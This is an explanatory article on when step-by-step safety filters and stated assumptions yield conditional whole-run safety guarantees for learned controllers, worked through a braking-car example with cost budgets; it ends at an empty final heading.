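# Conditional safety guarantees in learned control: when step-by-step checks keep the whole run safe

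## Background: a learned controller, a check at each step, and safety over the whole run

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine, such as a car or a drone, using a rule learned from data or by trial and error. Learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. Robots have learned skills this way that engineers find hard to program by hand, but the method by itself does not guarantee that a robot will avoid dangerous actions during or after training.

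Engineers have two main ways to add a safety assurance to a learned controller. One is to build safety into training by searching for the best controller among those whose expected safety cost stays under a limit. The other is to leave the controller alone and add a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out and replaces actions that fail. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) contrast the two in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and work on the training side. They accept that filters can guarantee the safety of the running system, but object that a filter does not help to find a good controller within the safety limits.

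A filter works one step at a time, but the people in and around the machine need the whole run to be safe. A proof that step-by-step filtering keeps the whole run safe always rests on assumptions, for instance that the filter has the correct value for the road's grip. The guarantee is therefore conditional, meaning that the run is safe if these assumptions hold. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use the same point in *The Safety Filter* to answer critics who think such work aims at "absolute safety". In their view, a guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure.

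### States, actions, costs and context

Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$. At step $t$ the machine is in a state $s_t$, a list of the quantities that matter for what happens next, such as position and speed. The controller picks an action $a_t$ by its policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns to each state an action or a probability for each action. The machine and its surroundings then move to a new state according to the dynamics:

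$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\kappa(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The next state follows a probability distribution $P$ that depends on the current state, the action and the context $\kappa$, meaning conditions such as road friction or traffic density that affect what is safe. Each step also has a safety cost $c_\kappa(s_t, a_t) \ge 0$, which is zero when nothing is wrong and grows with the danger.

This notation comes from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), where the context can also change from step to step, a condition known as nonstationarity. In Tomashevskiy's simulated motorway-merging task, the context consists of the traffic density, the aggressiveness of the other drivers and the noise in the sensors. A controller often can't observe the context directly and has to use an estimate $\hat\kappa_t$ based on the states,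 actions and costs so far. Control engineers use other letters for much the same objects. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the dynamics as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input and $w$ is a disturbance that accounts for the randomness.

### The safety filter as a loop

At every time step the controller and the filter go through the same sequence:

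1. The controller observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The filter tests the proposal against a local rule.
3. If the proposal passes, the machine executes it unchanged. If it fails, the filter substitutes an action that passes.
4. The machine moves to its next state, the filter records the cost, and the loop starts again.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple version with the local rule $c(s_t, a_t) \le \tau_t$, where the local threshold $\tau_t$ is the most cost that the filter allows at step $t$. The actions that pass this test in the current state make up the safe action set. The filter can replace a proposed action that fails the test with the closest action in that set, or with one from a fallback, a simple controller that engineers trust for safety.

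These filters are also called shields, especially where the actions are discrete or the rule comes from formal logic. Their main advantage is that nobody has to verify the learned policy, which may be a large neural network. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, point out that verifying the fallback is enough, and that the fallback can be as simple as a linear controller. On four simulated driving tasks, Tomashevskiy's filter cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 without retraining the policy. Some collisions remained, so a run can still end in a collision even when a filter checks every action.

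Researchers differ somewhat on what counts as a safety filter. Hsu and colleagues define it as a component that monitors the system in operation and changes the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, use a stricter definition, under which a policy is a safety filter only if it keeps the system inside the safe set at all later times. This excludes a component that checks and replaces actions but still lets the car crash. The looser definition is more convenient for judging a design, because a component can be called a safety filter before the designer has proved that it keeps the system safe.

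### Two goals for a whole run

"The run was safe" can mean that no violation occurred at any step: the car never touched another vehicle, the drone never hit the ground. It can also mean that the total cost over $T$ steps stayed within a budget $d$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_\kappa(s_t, a_t) \le d.$$

A budget suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as briefly driving rather close to other cars, but not harms such as a crash. Formally, the no-violation goal is a budget with a cost of 1 for each violation and $d = 0$, but in practice the two goals need different filters. A filter that enforces a budget has to track the remaining budget $B_t$, which is the total allowance $d$ minus the cost incurred before step $t$.

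A designer must also choose whether the limit applies to every run or only to the average over many runs. The standard framework of safe reinforcement learning uses the average. A constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace to Altman's work of 1999, consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a limit on the cost. In its most common form the task is to find the policy that solves

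$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs that the policy $\pi$ could produce. Wachi and colleagues explain the popularity of this form by its convenience. Expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so an algorithm can fold the two into one objective, with a weight on the cost, and apply the usual learning methods.

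A limit on expected total cost still allows individual runs to exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is $d = 10$ and a policy incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 100 in the other. Its expected cost is 10, so it satisfies the constraint, even though one run in ten costs ten times the budget. Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels. Constraints at the top level hold with certainty, those at the middle level hold with a stated probability, and a limit on expected total cost belongs to the bottom level, where the method only encourages safe behaviour. Wachi and colleagues count seven formulations in common use, including one that requires total cost to stay within budget on every run (strictly, with probability 1) and one that requires cost to stay under a limit at every step.

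A small enough limit on expected cost also limits the probability that a run is unsafe. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the probability that a run contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of them. A limit of 0.01 on the expected cost therefore means that at most one run in a hundred contains a violation. A limit of 10 gives no useful bound, since no probability exceeds 1. A low probability of violation also doesn't guarantee a low expected cost. If one run in a thousand goes wrong and contains 100 unsafe steps, the probability of a violation is only 0.001, but the expected cost is 0.1, ten times the limit of 0.01. Mestres and colleagues make the general point that a well-chosen cost can enforce a limit on the probability of failure, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

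### A car, an obstacle and a budget

One example can illustrate all of these ideas. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a possible obstacle, such as the end of a stationary queue, and has no room to steer around it. Each time step lasts 0.1 s and the run has $T = 100$ steps, or 10 s. The state is the car's speed and its gap to the obstacle, and the action is how hard to accelerate or brake. The car must never hit the obstacle.

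It also has a budget of $d = 10$ units of proximity cost, which rises as the car gets closer to other road users. Tomashevskiy uses this type of cost because collisions are rare in short simulations, while near misses are frequent enough to measure. If the car uses 7 units in its first 40 steps, it has $B_{40} = 3$ units left for the remaining 60 steps.

The context is road friction, which limits how hard the car can brake. A car with speed $v$ and constant deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. Liikenneturva's *Stopping distance*, a calculator from the Finnish road safety organisation, uses one mean deceleration for each type of surface. At 20 m/s these figures imply very different distances, even with no allowance for reaction time:

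| Road surface | Mean deceleration | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Can the car stop within 30 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9 m/s² | 22 m | Yes |
| Wet | 6 m/s² | 33 m | No |
| Snow | 3 m/s² | 67 m | No |
| Ice | 1.5 m/s² | 133 m | No |

Real cars vary, as Liikenneturva warns. Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* lists braking distances of 27 m on a dry road and 40 m on a wet one for an average family car at 70 km/h. The wet-road distance implies a deceleration of about 4.7 m/s², so the example's value of 5 m/s² is realistic for a wet road.

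Friction is a difficult context because the car cannot simply measure it. Ojala (2026) notes in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that on-board sensors can generally reveal the available friction only when the tyres are at the limits of their grip. Gentle driving therefore provides little information about how hard the car could brake, and the filter has to rely on an estimate until an emergency.

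### A check that passes too late

Suppose the filter uses the most obvious local rule: reject an action if it leads to a collision within the next time step. At 5 m/s² the car needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 5} = 40 \text{ m}$$

to stop. Now let it be 30 m from the obstacle, with a policy that proposes to hold its speed. In the next 0.1 s the car travels 2 m. A gap of 28 m remains, there is no collision, and the check passes. Yet the collision is already unavoidable. Even if the car had braked as hard as it could from 30 m, it would have hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

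If the car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 2 m a step, and the filter's check passes 18 times in a row after the last chance to stop, at 38 m, 36 m and so on down to 4 m. The check first fails at 2 m, when full braking would only slow the car to 19.5 m/s before the impact. All 18 passes were correct, since none of the actions caused a collision within its own step.

An action that violates no constraint now can lead to a state from which failure is certain. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control in *Human-AI Safety*, where they also use the example of a car approaching stopped traffic. Hsu and colleagues therefore separate the constraint set, which contains the states in which no failure has happened yet, from a safe set, whose states all allow the machine to avoid failure for good. In their example, a drone flying at an obstacle too fast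 to avoid it is already unsafe, even though it is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything.

Step-by-step checks can also fail to keep a whole run within a budget. A filter that accepts any action that uses at most 0.2 units can approve all 100 steps and let the car use 20 units, twice its budget of 10. Choosing step limits that add up to the budget prevents this.

### What could close the gap

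The most direct repair is a better local rule. The filter can check whether the car could still stop after the proposed action, instead of checking only that the next 0.1 s is free of collisions. It then lets the car hold its speed only while the gap is at least 42 m, because the car travels 2 m during the step and needs another 40 m to brake. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives the general condition that a filter that falls back on braking must look ahead for longer than the vehicle needs to stop. The car needs 4 s, or 40 steps, while the obvious rule looks ahead by one step.

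A longer look-ahead works only if a safe action also exists at every later step. The filter must therefore keep the car in viable states, those from which some sequence of available actions stays safe for the rest of the run. Kim and colleagues warn that a geometric rule such as "keep clear of the obstacle" may not ensure this, because the brakes may be too weak for the car to follow it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when it finds no safe action.

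The context the filter assumes must also be correct. A filter that uses the dry-road figure of 9 m/s² would let the car get within about 22 m of the obstacle before braking. On a road that allows only 5 m/s², the car would then hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s, even though the filter had applied a sound rule correctly.

Finally, conditions must not change too much before the manoeuvre is over. Tomashevskiy's safety claims for the merging controller depend on this, as well as on accurate context estimates, valid constraints and a safe action or fallback at each step. If the car starts braking 40 m from the obstacle, having correctly estimated that it can decelerate at 5 m/s², it slows to about 14 m/s over the first 20 m. If the road then turns to ice, the car can decelerate at only 1.5 m/s² and reaches the obstacle at nearly 12 m/s.

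## Stating exactly what is guaranteed and under which assumptions

A designer can turn the car's braking rule into a conditional guarantee by writing out everything it relies on. Suppose that the car starts at 20 m/s, at least 40 m from a stationary obstacle, that it measures its speed and gap exactly, and that it can decelerate at 5 m/s² or more throughout the run. A filter that brakes as soon as holding speed would leave too little room to stop then keeps the car from ever hitting the obstacle. The suppositions together make up the assumption $A$, the absence of a collision is the safety property $S$, and the guarantee has the logical form

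$$A \Rightarrow S,$$

or "if $A$, then $S$".

The proof concerns a model of the car. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) therefore distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which holds for the model, from an operational guarantee, which holds for the real machine in its real surroundings. If the model is safe and the assumption holds, the real car is safe too. Without the assumption, the theorem is still true of the model but does not apply to the car.

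### When the assumption fails or can never hold

The implication rules out only one of four possible combinations:

| | Run is safe | Run is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | Possible | Ruled out |
| Assumption fails | Possible | Possible |

A run can go well even when a guarantee's assumption fails. Mestres and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy can exceed its safety constraint during training, but their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone used fewer trial runs than the theorem requires. The robots were still safer than the theorem's loose bounds would suggest. This is evidence for the training method, but the theorem did not guarantee the result.

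The implication also requires nothing of the system once the assumption has failed. Suppose the road allows only 4.5 m/s² of braking. A filter that brakes at 40 m hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, while one that stops braking when it detects the slippery road hits it at 20 m/s. Both satisfy the same guarantee. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, which could stop serving any planes if 100 arrive at once. They argue that a system should still do as well as it can after an assumption fails, and that the designer has to specify this as a separate requirement.

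They also point out that a system can satisfy the implication by making its own assumption false. In their example, a football coach promises to win the match if no player gets injured, and can keep the promise by injuring one. A learned controller could make its assumption false by accident, for instance by driving so gently that the friction estimate never becomes accurate.

If the assumption can never hold, the guarantee is trivially true. "If the sensors have no error, the car never crashes" is true of every real car, including one without brakes, because every real sensor has some error. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) warns against verifying a model only for zero measurement noise, since a monitor on the real system would then report a failed assumption almost all the time.

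Assumptions that are each reasonable can also contradict one another. A designer might assume that a car is travelling at 20 m/s, that an obstacle appears 30 m ahead, that the car can decelerate at no more than 5 m/s², and that a safe action exists at every step. These can't all be true, because the car needs 40 m to stop. The designer can rule out such contradictions by describing one realistic run in which every assumption holds.

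### Proving one component safe by relying on another

The braking filter gets its figure for the available deceleration from another component, the estimator, rather than measuring friction itself. It can protect the car only if that figure is not too high. To prove such a system safe by assume-guarantee reasoning, the designer proves one component safe under an assumption, then proves that another component meets the assumption.

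Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write $\langle A, M, P \rangle$ for the claim that whenever component $M$ is part of a system that satisfies $A$, the system also has property $P$. The simplest rule for combining two such claims is

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A \rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \,\|\, M_2, P \rangle}$$

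The premises above the line are that $M_1$ has property $P$ under assumption $A$, and that $M_2$ satisfies $A$ without any assumption of its own. They imply that the two components running together have property $P$. The second premise discharges $A$, so the conclusion does not depend on it as an unproved assumption.

In the car, $M_1$ is the filter with the brakes, $M_2$ is the estimator, and $A$ is the claim that the estimate never exceeds the true deceleration. The second claim is demanding because it requires the estimator to satisfy $A$ however the car drives. If the estimator is accurate only after hard braking, and the filter brakes in time only when the estimator is accurate, the argument is circular and the rule doesn't apply.

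Păsăreanu and colleagues tried the method on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using a neural network to interpret camera images. They first checked that the controller kept the aircraft on the taxiway when perception was perfect. An algorithm then worked backwards from states where the aircraft had left the taxiway and excluded every sequence of network outputs that could lead there. The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, meaning that a perception component satisfies it exactly when the aircraft stays on the taxiway. They couldn't prove that the actual network satisfies this assumption, because the network is too complex and the camera and lighting are too hard to model. Instead, they propose monitoring whether the network's outputs satisfy the assumption.

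A weak assumption is better than a strong one because it holds in more situations. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, look for assumptions that constrain only the environment and are as weak as possible. For a filter that needs only 5 m/s², assuming that the road is dry is needlessly strong, because the filter works just as well on many wet roads.

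### How much a doubtful assumption adds to the risk

Assumptions about a real road are rarely certain. In every unsafe run, the assumption either held or failed, so

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{unsafe and } A) + P(\text{unsafe and not } A) \le P(\text{unsafe and } A) + P(\text{not } A).$$

The inequality holds because the unsafe runs in which $A$ fails are a subset of all runs in which $A$ fails. Suppose a proof limits the first term to 0.1%, and the road allows less than 5 m/s² in 5% of runs. The probability of an unsafe run is then at most 5.1%, and nearly all of that bound comes from the chance that the assumption fails. A better proof that halves the first term lowers the bound only to 5.05%, while an assumption that fails half as often lowers it to 2.6%.

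A published probability of success may count runs in which the assumption failed. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, and a run satisfies it if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. The car in the example satisfies its contract with a probability of at least 99.9%, even though as many as 5.1% of its runs may be unsafe.

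The bound is conservative because it counts every run with a failed assumption as unsafe. If only one in ten of those runs ended in a collision, the total would be 0.6%. The designer would need separate evidence for the one-in-ten figure, since the proof doesn't cover those runs. The 5% is also an average. If the slippery runs all fall on icy days, there could be 18 days a year when the guarantee doesn't apply.

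When $A$ consists of several assumptions, the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Five assumptions that each fail in 1% of runs can add up to 5 percentage points to the risk. Ruchkin and colleagues estimate the probability that each assumption holds while the system is running and combine the estimates, for instance by multiplying them. Multiplying five probabilities of 99% gives 95.1%, close to the 95% implied by the sum, but multiplying requires the assumptions to be independent.

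### From every run to the average run

The safety property should be stated as precisely as the assumption. "Safe with 99% probability" may refer to a single step or to the whole run. For instance, the second level of Brunke and colleagues' classification sets a probability for each constraint at each time step, while Mestres and colleagues set one for the entire run.

The table lists five types of guarantee from strongest to weakest, for a run of $T$ steps and a small probability $\delta$:

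| Type | Formal condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory | No violation under any disturbance in a given set | Violations under disturbances outside the set |
| Probability one | $P(\text{no violation in the run}) = 1$ | Violations in cases to which the probability model assigns zero probability |
| Probability over the run | $P(\text{no violation in the run}) \ge 1-\delta$ | Violations in a fraction $\delta$ of runs |
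| Probability at each step | $P(\text{violation at step } t) \le \delta$ for every $t$ | A violation in every run, if $\delta \ge 1/T$ |
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}] \le T\delta$ | A step at which a violation is certain, if $T\delta \ge 1$ |

If the disturbances stay in the given set, each type of guarantee implies the ones below it, but the reverse is not true. Take $T = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If every run contains exactly one violation, at a step drawn uniformly at random, each step has a 1% risk but no run is safe. If that violation always comes at step 50, the expected number of violations is still 1, but the risk at step 50 is 100%.

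The difference between safety on "every trajectory" and safety with "probability one" matters when the probability model is wrong. For example, a model fitted to summer driving may assign zero probability to ice, so a car that crashes only on ice would be safe with probability one under that model.

When costs vary in size, a limit on the expected total allows even more. As the earlier example showed, an expected cost of 10 is compatible with a cost of 100 in one run out of ten. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add that low-cost steps can offset a high-cost one within a single run. With a limit of 10 over 100 steps, the car could incur a cost of 0.05 at 99 steps and 5 at the remaining one. The total of 9.95 would be within the limit, even though one step cost 50 times the average allowance. Xiong and colleagues therefore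 count only the amount by which each step exceeds its own limit, so steps below the limit cannot offset steps above it.

Discounting can weaken a guarantee further. Many learning methods multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. Mestres and colleagues calculate how this affects a limit that would otherwise keep the probability of an unsafe run below $\delta$. By their formula, discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ over 100 steps raises the guaranteed bound on that probability from 1% to about 1.7%.

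The designer must also state when the guarantee applies. Wachi and colleagues found that some algorithms guarantee safety throughout training and others only after training has converged. A controller that continues to learn on the road needs the first kind. They also note that constraints that must hold with probability one usually provide more safety but less reward than constraints that must hold only on average.

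### Four ways to deal with an assumption

Designers can sort assumptions by how, if at all, they can discharge them:

| How to discharge it | Example for the car | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prove it in advance | The filter's software always finishes its calculation within 0.1 s | The proof's own assumptions, such as working hardware |
| Estimate it with a known error | The measured gap is within 0.5 m of the true gap in 99.9% of measurements | The 0.1%, and the match between test and road conditions |
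| Check it during operation | The distance sensor has sent a reading within the last 0.1 s | The time between failure and response |
| No check is possible in time | The road surface will not change over the next 40 m | The whole assumption |

Estimated assumptions contribute to $P(\text{not } A)$. A runtime check can hand control to a fallback when an assumption fails, but it can use only what the system can observe. The taxiing aircraft may not have access to its true position, so it relies on the network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues can build a monitor that uses only the network's estimates, but this monitor must be at least as strict as one that also uses the true position.

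Assumptions about the future are the hardest to verify. An engineer may learn that a road was icy only after the car has crashed. One common assumption is that operating conditions will follow the same distribution as the design data. Tests can detect a shift that has already happened, but they can't rule out one in the next few seconds.

A designer can sometimes replace an assumption that is hard to check with one that is easier. The assumption that the surface will not change is stronger than the car needs. The designer can instead assume that the surface will allow braking of at least 3 m/s². This permits changes in the surface, and the designer can check it against weather records and tests on snow. However, the stopping distance increases from 40 m to 67 m.

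### Three assumptions that hide the difficulty

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems. They found that papers often leave assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified, and rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. In their view, a proper assumption must be possible to satisfy and possible to prove false, so they left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which cannot be proved false.

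Three common faults make an assumption look more useful than it is. The assumptions Tomashevskiy lists for the merging controller include an example of each.

One problem is a missing number, as in the assumption that context estimates are "sufficiently accurate". If "sufficiently" means accurate enough to prevent a crash, no crash can count against the guarantee, because anyone can conclude afterwards that the estimate was not accurate enough. An engineer can test the assumption that the estimate exceeds the true deceleration by at most 0.5 m/s². The designer can also use this bound to set the stopping distance. If the estimate is 5 m/s², the filter should plan for 4.5 m/s² and allow 44 m to stop.

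Another fault is to assume the conclusion, as in "the constraints are valid". If a valid constraint is defined as one that keeps the car safe, the theorem is circular. The designer should describe the constraint without mentioning safety, for instance that the gap after each step is at least $v^2/(2b)$, with $b$ no higher than the true deceleration. The proof must then show that this gap prevents a collision.

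The remaining fault is to assume something about the whole future, such as "a safe action exists at every step". Nobody can check this assumption at the start of a run, and making it means assuming much of what the proof was supposed to establish. Xiong and colleagues instead put a condition on the starting state. They begin with the set of unsafe states and work backwards, at each step adding the states from which every action has some chance of leading into the set. If the starting state is outside the final set, some policy never reaches an unsafe state. For the car, the starting gap must be at least 40 m.

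This calculation requires knowing where each action can lead. The learning algorithm of Xiong and colleagues starts without that knowledge, so they accept early violations of the constraint and prove a limit on the total violation instead.

### How close a guarantee can come to being unconditional

An unconditional guarantee would depend on no assumptions. Mathematicians can prove such statements about a model, but every claim about a real car assumes at least that the model fits the car. Stronger guarantees tend to require more prior knowledge. In the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a model needs little more than a reward and a definition of the states and actions, and offers no guarantee of its own. Methods based on Gaussian processes, which learn the dynamics along with a measure of uncertainty, can keep a system within its constraints with a stated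 probability, but the designer has to supply a model of the noise and a prior description of how the dynamics may behave.

A mechanical speed limit gives a nearly unconditional guarantee. A car whose motor cannot drive it faster than 5 m/s (18 km/h) can stop within about 8 m, even on ice that limits braking to 1.5 m/s². This holds for any learned policy and any friction estimate, as long as the filter always assumes the road is icy. The guarantee still requires that the brakes work, that the road is level and that the car detects obstacles at least 8 m away. The limit also reduces the car's speed by three quarters.

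Worst-case design is another way to rely on fewer assumptions. Brunke and colleagues describe robust control, which uses one fixed controller that keeps the system stable under every disturbance in a bounded set. Robust model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans at each step, can also keep the system within its constraints. One common version plans with tighter limits than the real ones, leaving enough margin for the largest deviation the disturbances can cause. These guarantees involve no probabilities and hold even if the controller can't identify the current context, but the designer must know the set of disturbances, and robust control is largely restricted to linear systems.

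How much performance is lost depends on how much the designer includes in the set. A car that can see 40 m ahead may drive at 20 m/s if the road always allows braking of at least 5 m/s², but only at 11 m/s (39 km/h) if the filter must allow for ice, where braking is limited to 1.5 m/s². Schoellig and colleagues warn that strict constraints can be too conservative under uncertainty, or even impossible to satisfy.

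If a car on ice can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s² on level ground, the friction coefficient is about 0.15. On a 15% downhill slope, gravity then cancels the entire braking force, and the car can't stop, whatever its speed. A filter designed for every physically possible road would therefore never let the car set off. The designer has to exclude some roads, and the guarantee then assumes that the car will never meet one of them.

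## Choosing per-step limits that add up to the total budget

In the earlier example, the car has a budget of 10 units for 100 steps, so a limit of 0.1 units per step keeps it within budget. The limits can also differ from step to step. If every step stays within its limit, the total stays within the sum of the limits, so any fixed limits that add up to at most 10 will work.

Fixed limits waste any budget the car leaves unused. If the car incurs no cost in its first 50 steps, a fixed limit of 0.1 lets it use only 5 units in the last 50, although all 10 units remain. A filter can avoid this by recalculating the limit from the remaining budget.

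### Why the total stays within the budget

Let $c_t$ be the cost of step $t$. The remaining budget starts at $B_0 = d$, and the filter updates it after each step:

$$B_{t+1} = B_t - c_t.$$

Suppose that costs are never negative and that every step satisfies

$$c_t \le \tau_t \le B_t.$$

Then $B_{t+1} = B_t - c_t \ge B_t - \tau_t \ge 0$, so no step can push the remaining budget below zero. After the last step,

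$$0 \le B_T = d - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t,$$

and the total cost is therefore at most $d$.

The argument applies to every run, not just to the average, and it works for any policy and any dynamics. It also limits the running total at every step. When costs are non-negative, this adds nothing to the limit on the final total, because the running total is never higher than at the end, but it matters when some costs are negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car that refuels on its route. Refueling has a negative fuel cost, but the car must reach the filling station on the fuel it already has. The paper defines an anytime constraint, under which the running total must stay within the budget at every step with probability 1.

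The most obvious way to recalculate the limit is an equal split, which divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps:

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{T-t}.$$

Tomashevskiy's filter uses this formula but adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks in dense or changing traffic. Both changes only lower the threshold, so the proof still holds.

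Tomashevskiy's theorem about the total cost requires a stronger condition: the thresholds themselves must add up to no more than the budget. An equal split can break this condition in a very safe run. If the car incurs no cost, its threshold rises from 10/100 to 10/99 and eventually to 10/1, and the thresholds add up to about 52, over a budget of 10. The proof from the remaining budget still applies to this run, because each threshold is at most $B_t$.

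Both proofs assume that some action passes the test at every step. How often this is true depends on the rule for $\tau_t$.

### Two simple rules and how each can fail

If the remaining budget is split equally among the remaining steps and the costs are accurate, the threshold never falls. A step with $c_t \le B_t/(T-t)$ leaves at least $B_t(T-t-1)/(T-t)$ for the other $T-t-1$ steps, so the next threshold is at least $B_t/(T-t)$. Tomashevskiy describes the filter as becoming stricter once costs have accumulated. By this calculation, however, the budget part of the threshold can tighten only after a step exceeds its limit, and any other tightening must come from the traffic factor.

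The opposite approach is to set $\tau_t = B_t$ and allow anything that still fits in the budget. This also satisfies the conditions of the proof and gives the policy more freedom.

Suppose a lorry cuts in at step 60 and every available action costs at least 3 units. At every other step the car has a zero-cost action, but its policy proposes following the traffic closely, which costs 0.3 units.

With an equal split, the filter rejects every one of these proposals before step 60, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 10/40 = 0.25. When the lorry appears, every action has a cost above 0.25, so the safe action set is empty even though the car still has its entire budget of 10. Even with the full budget left, the threshold would be 3 or more only in the last three steps of the run.

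If the filter allows anything up to $B_t$, the car follows closely for 33 steps and has 0.1 units left. The safe action set is again empty at step 60, and this time the remaining budget can't cover the cost. The lorry brings the total to 12.9.

The failure of the equal split is easier to repair. The proof requires only $\tau_t \le B_t$, so when no action passes, the filter can raise that step's threshold just enough to allow the action that uses the least budget, provided that the remaining budget covers it. The car then uses 3 units and has 7 left. But three lorries would use 9 units, and a fourth would exceed the budget.

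Unequal shares help if the designer knows when costs will occur. For example, the ten steps around a motorway entrance could get 0.5 units each and the other 90 steps about 0.056. Unequal shares don't help much with a single large cost at an unknown time. To allow for a cost of 3 at any one of ten steps, the designer would have to set all ten limits to 3, for a total of 30, even though the car will need only one of them.

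McMahan and Zhu identify a case in which limiting each step to $B_t$ is enough. If every state offers an action that uses none of the budget, the car can always avoid using more, so no allowed action leads to a dead end. Otherwise, the filter has to look ahead to rule out actions that do.

### Reserving enough for the worst case

The filter can reserve money for the lorry, so to speak, by calculating the least cost that the car can be sure of not exceeding from each state. Call this amount $W_t(s)$. It is zero after the last step, and the designer can calculate it backwards from there:

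$$W_T(s) = 0, \qquad W_t(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \max_{s'} W_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

The maximum covers every state $s'$ that can follow state $s$ and action $a$, so it represents the worst luck, and the minimum represents the best choice of action. The filter then allows an action only if its cost plus the worst-case cost of the rest of the run fits in the remaining budget:

$$c(s_t,a) + \max_{s'} W_{t+1}(s') \le B_t.$$

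If the run starts with $W_0(s_0) \le d$, at least one action passes at every step. At the start, the action that attains the minimum passes. After any passing action, the next state satisfies $W_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \le B_t - c_t = B_{t+1}$, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. The rule is no stricter than necessary, because if an action fails the test, then however the car behaves afterwards, some possible sequence of events takes it over budget.

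In the example, the worst-case future cost is 3 until the lorry has passed. The filter allows close following for 23 steps, while at least 3.3 units remain, and then keeps the last 3.1 units in reserve. The lorry uses 3 of these, bringing the total cost to 9.9. If a lorry could cut in at any step, but only once, a reserve of 3 would still be enough.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove a version of this rule for runs in which each step causes either one unit of damage or none. They calculate a minimal budget for each state and action pair. A policy that depends only on the current state and the remaining budget satisfies the limit with probability 1 if and only if it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget.

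The minimal budget depends on which events are possible but not on how likely they are. Castellano and colleagues can therefore learn it from relatively few samples. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, trying each action in each state

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

times is enough to see all of them with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 2,100 trials per combination. If the rarest event has a probability of one in a million, the number rises to about 21 million. A filter that has never seen a lorry cut in will not reserve anything for one.

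Finding the policy that earns the most reward within the budget is harder. McMahan and Zhu prove that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Deciding when to use a limited budget is like the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. With two budgets, even finding a policy that keeps to both is NP-hard. The recursion for $W_t$ relies on one action using the least budget, but with separate budgets for proximity and harsh braking, the action that saves one may use up the other.

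### When the filter underestimates costs

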